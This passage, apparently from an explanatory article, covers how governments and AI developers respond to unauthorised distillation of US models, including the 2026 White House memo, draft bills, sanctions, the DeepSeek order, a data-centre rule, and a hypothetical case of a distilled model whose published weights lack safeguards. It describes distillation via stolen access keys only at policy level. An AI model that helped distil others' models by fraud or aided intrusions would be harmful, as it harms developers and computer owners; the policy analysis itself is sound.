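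The developers' best reply is that using a stolen identity to buy answers as training data is dishonest, whatever one thinks about the training itself. Anthropic isn't well placed to make even this argument. In 2025 a federal judge found that training on books was fair use but that Anthropic's building a library of pirated copies was not, and the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. The objection therefore seems strong against a copyright claim but much weaker against a claim over stolen access keys, because a developer's own piracy doesn't excuse fraud by a distiller.

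### What governments have done

In a memorandum on 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distil US models. He said the administration would work with US companies to identify the campaigns and build defences, and would look for ways to punish offenders. The New Indian Express reported that China's foreign ministry called the claims groundless.

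In the same week, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously backed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The draft would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy US models, and to consider sanctions, according to *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* (The Straits Times). The bill was apparently not yet law in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the federal government to pass it.

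A second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, became public in October. It would have the US National Institute of Standards and Technology define a distillation attack and write voluntary guidance on preventing one. The definition could help distinguish attacks from the legitimate distillation that developers also do. CyberScoop's coverage mentions no penalties in the bill.

The Commerce Department could act without a new law by putting distillers on its Entity List, which restricts what US suppliers may sell to listed companies. Commerce needs only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a company threatens US interests, a much lower standard than a developer would face in court. Commerce had listed nobody over distillation by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Listing may not deter distillers much.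 Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025 for helping China's military modernise, and Anthropic says that Zhipu was distilling Claude in the summer of 2026.

The US measures that took effect in the autumn had other stated grounds:

- On 19 October the government sanctioned five Chinese companies over the alleged theft of trade secrets related to Google's AI. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, doesn't describe the theft as distillation. A week later, China published draft rules that would let it punish foreign entities for infringing Chinese trade secrets, with comments open until 24 November.
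- On 20 October the Department of Homeland Security published an order removing DeepSeek's products from federal civilian systems. Its stated concern was that user data could reach the Chinese government, according to the previous week's edition of Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026).
- On 19 November a Commerce rule took effect on overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Some operators must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue.

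The data-centre rule may limit distillers more than the measures that mention distillation do. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that defences against distillation mainly slow updates to existing models, whereas a lack of computing power would affect the long training runs behind new ones. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

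### Once the student's weights are public

Suppose Larkspur wins in court a year after its rival published Finch's weights. The judge can award damages, order the rival to stop distributing Finch, and perhaps order it to delete its copies. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-app company, delete face-recognition models it had built from users' photos, but Everalbum had not released those models to the public. If 40,000 people have downloaded Finch, the order doesn't bind them, and Larkspur doesn't know who they are.

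Larkspur could still ask download sites and cloud companies to remove Finch. Removal would make the model harder to find and might keep large businesses away from it. But someone could upload it again under another name, perhaps after fine-tuning it, and Larkspur would have to show that the new model came from Finch. Comparing the two models' weights directly would help.

A government can discourage use of the student more widely by refusing to buy anything built on it. The DeepSeek order covers AI tools based on the company's open-source code, and federal suppliers must also keep DeepSeek out of their own systems. A supplier that wants government work therefore has a reason to avoid the model altogether, but a programmer in another country can ignore the order.

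Damages are also a limited remedy. A US judgment is hard to collect from a company with no assets in the United States, and payment doesn't give the student a safeguard it lacks. If Finch helps people break into computers, it will still do so after the rival has paid. Larkspur gains more from acting before Finch's weights are released, while one company still holds every copy.
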